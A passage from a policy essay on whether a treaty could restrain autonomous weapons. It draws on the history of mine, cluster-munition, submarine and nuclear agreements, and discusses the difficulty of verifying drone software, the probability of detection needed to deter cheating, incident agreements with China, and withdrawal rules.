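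Autonomous weapons do badly on most of these points. Armies expect them to be valuable, many countries could build them, and "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is much less clear than "no gas". In their favour, few armies depend on them yet, and a weapon is easier to renounce before generals have built their plans around it. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch, warned in March that states could be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited. But governments may refuse to give up a weapon before they know how useful it is.

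Scharre and Lamberth concluded that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing on its success". Six of the entries are tacit understandings or voluntary arrangements, and all six had at least some success. Five of the six failures were legally binding. This comparison probably overstates how well informal restraint works, because tacit understandings that fail rarely leave documents for historians to find. The finding is still a good reason to doubt that legal force alone would make a treaty work.

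Some writers argue that states keep to limits in wartime mainly because they fear that the enemy will respond in kind. Germany had poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against powers that could retaliate with gas. A treaty can help by making clear what counts as a violation, but it works only if states also fear retaliation.

### Maas's three lessons from nuclear weapons

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew three lessons from nuclear history. The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, but today there are nine. This is partly because of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and partly because a bomb is difficult to build. A voluntary 1987 agreement to restrict exports of missiles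 and uncrewed aircraft has become harder to sustain as drones have spread. Autonomous weapons are more like drones than bombs in how easily they can spread, so the lesson is only mildly encouraging.

Maas's second lesson is that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. American scientists helped persuade both superpowers that missile defences would fuel their arms race, and the two limited such defences in 1972. AI researchers have tried to play a similar part since their open letter of 2015. But governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead the development of AI, so many AI experts work for firms that sell to armed forces.

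The third lesson concerns "normal accidents", which happen because the parts of a complex system interact in ways its operators cannot foresee or follow. Maas expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to them and concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. If he is right, limits on where and for how long a swarm may operate are more useful than a human supervising it, because they reduce the damage when control fails.

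### Lasers, submarines, mines and cluster munitions

The blinding-laser protocol of 1995 succeeded partly because it is so narrow. It prohibits only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies gave up little, because they may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and have a similar effect in battle. Last-stage guidance, which leaves the choice of target to the pilot, could likewise substitute for autonomous weapons. But it is a much worse substitute for an army that wants to launch thousands of drones at once, since each drone needs a pilot.

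The limits on submarines failed because crews could not follow them and survive. Rules that the naval powers agreed to in 1930 and 1936 barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship until it had moved the ship's passengers and crew to safety. But a submarine had no room for them, and surfacing exposed it to attack. Both sides abandoned the rules in the Second World War.

The 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities also failed. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Adolf Hitler at first avoided bombing British cities for fear of retaliation, but German aircraft hit central London by mistake one night and Britain struck back. Bombing cities then became routine.

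Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. This counts against the second tier of the proposed treaty, which would allow most autonomous weapons within limits. A commander who must keep a radio link to a drone over a town while the enemy jams it is in a position similar to the submarine captain's. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people is closer to the kind of rule that has lasted.

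States have tried both regulating landmines and banning them. The 1980 protocol allowed armies to lay mines if they took steps to protect civilians, and many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in the ground. The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines outright, and 94 countries have since finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). This comparison slightly overstates the ban's effect, because the countries that joined were the ones most willing to give up mines.

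The Mine Ban Treaty has weakened as Europe has become more dangerous. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called these the most withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. The treaty still has 162 parties. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

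The cluster munitions treaty has a better record among its members. Mines Action Canada (2026), a campaign group, reports no confirmed case of a country using, producing or transferring the weapons after joining. Lithuania left in March 2025, which the ICRC called unprecedented for a global humanitarian treaty. Non-members Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine have used cluster munitions recently.

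The treaties on mines and cluster bombs are good evidence that most states keep their promises about weapons, at least while they feel safe. They are much weaker evidence about how rivals in an arms race would behave, because few of their members were competing with each other in these weapons.

### Why cheating would be hard to detect

When each side's restraint depends on the other's, each needs to know what the other is doing. This is unusually difficult with autonomous weapons, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into one that chooses its own targets, and the two can look identical.

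Human control leaves no reliable outward sign either. Radio traffic is a poor guide to whether a pilot is steering a drone, because an autonomous drone may also send video home and a piloted one may use a fibre-optic cable, which emits no radio signal.

Nuclear inspectors had physical evidence. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish the missiles by their warheads. No instrument can do the same for a drone's software. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

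Inspectors could examine the software directly, but a government would then have to show a rival how its weapons recognise targets, and the rival might learn how to disguise its tanks. The government could also install different software once the inspectors had left, far faster than it could replace missiles or enrichment plants. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that continuous monitoring, or functions built permanently into the hardware, might one day solve this second problem, but until then they consider inspection a weak solution.

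### What the proposed checks would find

Diplomats and researchers have proposed several other checks.

| Check | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records of each attack | A strike that nobody approved | Weapons in storage, and records that a state destroys or withholds |
| Exchanges about weapons reviews | Poor testing procedures | Weapons that a state does not mention |
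| Limits on visible hardware | Banned sizes or types of machine | New software in permitted machines |
| Rules on visible behaviour | A drone or ship that comes too close | AI inside command systems |
| Checks on computing | Large projects to train AI | Small programs on board a drone |

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a system of attack records in 2013. An army would record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack, keep the file secret, and give an international body only a short code computed from it. If investigators later obtained the file, they could recompute the code and detect any alteration. Such records could show that an officer had approved a strike in two seconds. But the records would be useful only if the state handed them over, and a state at war might refuse.

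Voluntary exchanges about weapons reviews, like those in the experts' December 2025 draft, would reveal less because each government would choose what to share. These exchanges might still reassure a state that suspects its rival of cutting back on testing.

Limits on visible hardware are the easiest to check. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of banning all small armed drones, whatever their software. The superpowers did something similar during the Cold War, limiting whole classes of missile because they could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. But the ban would also cover piloted drones, which cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, so neither Russia nor Ukraine would likely accept it. Limits on large uncrewed ships or aircraft may be more realistic, because these are fewer and visible by satellite.

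*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, explains that efforts to detect the misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and escapes monitoring. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) thought that, with enough preparation, agreements on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear agreements were. States would first need an affordable way to verify what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and a basic inspection system that they could quickly expand.

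Baker's conclusion is encouraging for a treaty on the most advanced AI models, but less so for one on autonomous weapons, because the program that guides a drone to its target can run on a small chip in the drone. Checks under a weapons treaty could therefore reveal some forbidden uses after the fact, but could rarely show how many autonomous weapons a rival had ready. This weakness matters more in a treaty meant to restrain an arms race than in one meant to protect civilians, because states race in response to what their rivals might have.

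### How good detection would have to be

A treaty can work without catching every violation. Suppose a state gains 1 unit by cheating, whether or not anyone finds out, and loses 3 units if it is caught. If p is the probability of being caught, cheating is worth 1 − 3p on average, while restraint is worth 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is greater than 1/3.

If cheating gains 2 units, it is worth 2 − 3p, and restraint pays only if p is above two in three. In general, the probability of detection has to exceed the gain divided by the penalty:

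| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the penalty is 3 | Detection needed if the penalty is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 8% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | Not even certain detection is enough | 50% |

The more useful a weapon is, the better the checks have to be. In the first payoff table above, racing gained a state 1 point, so a penalty of 3 points would deter it if the chance of detection were above one in three. If a technical breakthrough doubled the advantage, the same inspectors might no longer catch violations often enough to deter racing, and the treaty could fail even though its rules and its members' honesty had not changed.

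False accusations also weaken deterrence, and they are likely when legal and illegal drones look the same. Suppose inspectors catch 50% of cheats but also wrongly accuse 20% of honest states, and every accused state receives the same penalty of 3. An honest state then loses 0.6 on average. A cheat gains 1 but expects a penalty of 1.5, so it loses only 0.5 and does better than the honest state. The penalty deters cheating only if the difference between the two probabilities is more than one third, and here it is only 30 percentage points.

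Repeated inspections are more likely than a single one to expose a hidden programme. If each annual inspection has a 20% chance of exposing it, the chance rises to 36% within two years and 67% within five. This helps against a programme that takes years, but much less against an army that keeps legal drones and changes their software the night before an attack.

Someone also has to impose the penalty. The UN Security Council could not punish the United States, Russia or China, since each has a veto. For those three, the main penalty would be that their rivals stopped complying too, which would hurt a state only if it had benefited from its rivals' restraint.

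### Whether a treaty can work without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty without the major powers argue that it would still influence those powers, as the landmine ban influenced the United States. Abramson notes that although the United States never joined, it did not produce new anti-personnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also stopped exporting them until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, describes this as the end of a 32-year moratorium, which must have begun about five years before the treaty. The treaty therefore can't explain all of the restraint. The campaign that led to the treaty may explain more of it.

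This influence was also easy to reverse. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets American forces deploy mines anywhere and lets commanders decide where and when to use self-disarming mines.

A treaty can also shrink the market for a weapon. Israel has not joined the cluster munitions treaty, but in 2020 it announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons, perhaps partly for lack of customers. Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the Pentagon, so one large customer can be enough to revive an industry.

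Allies could have more influence. If most NATO countries banned autonomous weapons that target people, American planners could not count on them to use such weapons in a joint operation, and American companies would want a version those allies could buy. This pressure would be weaker for drones than for mines or cluster bombs, because a company could sell the same drone with one function switched off, while mines or cluster bombs might have to be replaced with a different product.

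Sceptics reply that such a treaty would bind only scrupulous countries. All 18 countries that still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so are outside the treaty banning them. Ukraine had joined the landmine ban when Russia invaded, and its foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control*, a 2024 Computer Weekly article, says the major powers will almost certainly stay out of a treaty on military AI. It quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged that many delegations put human control first but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

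Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than mines were. A mine leaves fragments and a crater, and doctors can recognise the wounds. Someone killed by an autonomous drone looks the same as someone killed by a pilot, and countries outside a treaty would not have to keep records of their attacks.

Such a treaty could keep most countries from acquiring weapons that seek out and attack people, and might make it harder for armed groups to buy them, even if it did little to slow the competition between the United States and China. But it could leave a small member more vulnerable to an aggressive neighbour, as the five European governments feared the ban on mines would.

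### Hotlines, incident agreements and understandings with China

Rivals can make an accidental war less likely without limiting their weapons. In 1972, after a series of collisions and near misses, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships and aircraft at sea, without either side having to give up any ships. Ships had to keep clear of each other and could not simulate attacks, and the two navies met regularly to discuss incidents.

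Similar rules could apply to machines. Scharre and Lamberth suggest agreeing on how autonomous vessels should behave near other ships and how armed machines should signal before they escalate. Each side could check the other's compliance without examining its software, which avoids much of the verification problem. If both sides had followed such rules in RAND's wargame, the uncrewed aircraft and submarines might have kept far enough apart to avoid the first shots. The rules would be less useful once one side had decided to impose a blockade.

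A hotline would be too slow to prevent a battle that begins within a fraction of a second, but it could help leaders decide afterwards whether the other side meant to attack. It would only help if the other side answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The United States and China have made some progress since then. In May 2024 their officials discussed the risks of AI, and their defence ministers agreed to keep military lines of communication open. But *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the Stanford International Policy Review, reports that China suspended planned talks on AI arms control. This may be a mistaken reference to the nuclear arms control talks, which China broke off in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Either way, if one side can suspend talks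 during a dispute, they may not be taking place when they are most needed.

These measures suit states that race mainly out of mistrust. Unlike the voluntary summit texts, an incident agreement can involve just two countries and deal with one danger. It would not stop either country from buying more drones, so it would reduce the risks of an arms race more than it would slow the race.

### How states could leave

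Governments will be more willing to join a treaty if they can leave it when circumstances change, but an easy exit makes the treaty less reassuring to everyone else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None of them specified conditions that would end the whole agreement, and most of their exit rules covered withdrawal by individual states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires a departing state to explain which "extraordinary events" led it to leave. States can still argue about whether a withdrawal was valid, as they have about North Korea's.

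Finke recommended four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI. He based this on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre, so that members would have time to stay ahead. The same reasoning leads to a different notice period for autonomous weapons. A state can have new software ready on the day it withdraws, but drones take longer. If one state has 50,000 piloted drones that it could convert to autonomous ones and its rival has 5,000, the rival needs enough notice to build or buy more.

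The landmine treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw and, like the CCW, keeps a state that is at war bound until the fighting stops, even if that state was attacked. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, and in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other parties said the treaty does not allow this. Poland and the Baltic states may have concluded that they had to leave before a war began. If so, a rule meant to keep states in the treaty encouraged some of them to leave.

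A treaty could release its members from their obligations towards any enemy that uses the banned weapons first. Britain, France and the Soviet Union attached such conditions to the 1925 ban on chemical warfare, which largely held on the battlefields of the Second World War. States that mainly fear falling behind might find such a treaty easier to accept. But each side would then want to keep banned weapons ready in case the other cheated, so the stockpiles would remain. The Red Cross would also object, because people's protection from machines would depend on what their governments had done.

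Another option is for the treaty to take effect only once certain countries have joined, so that no member is bound while its main rival is free. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, for example, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not done so.
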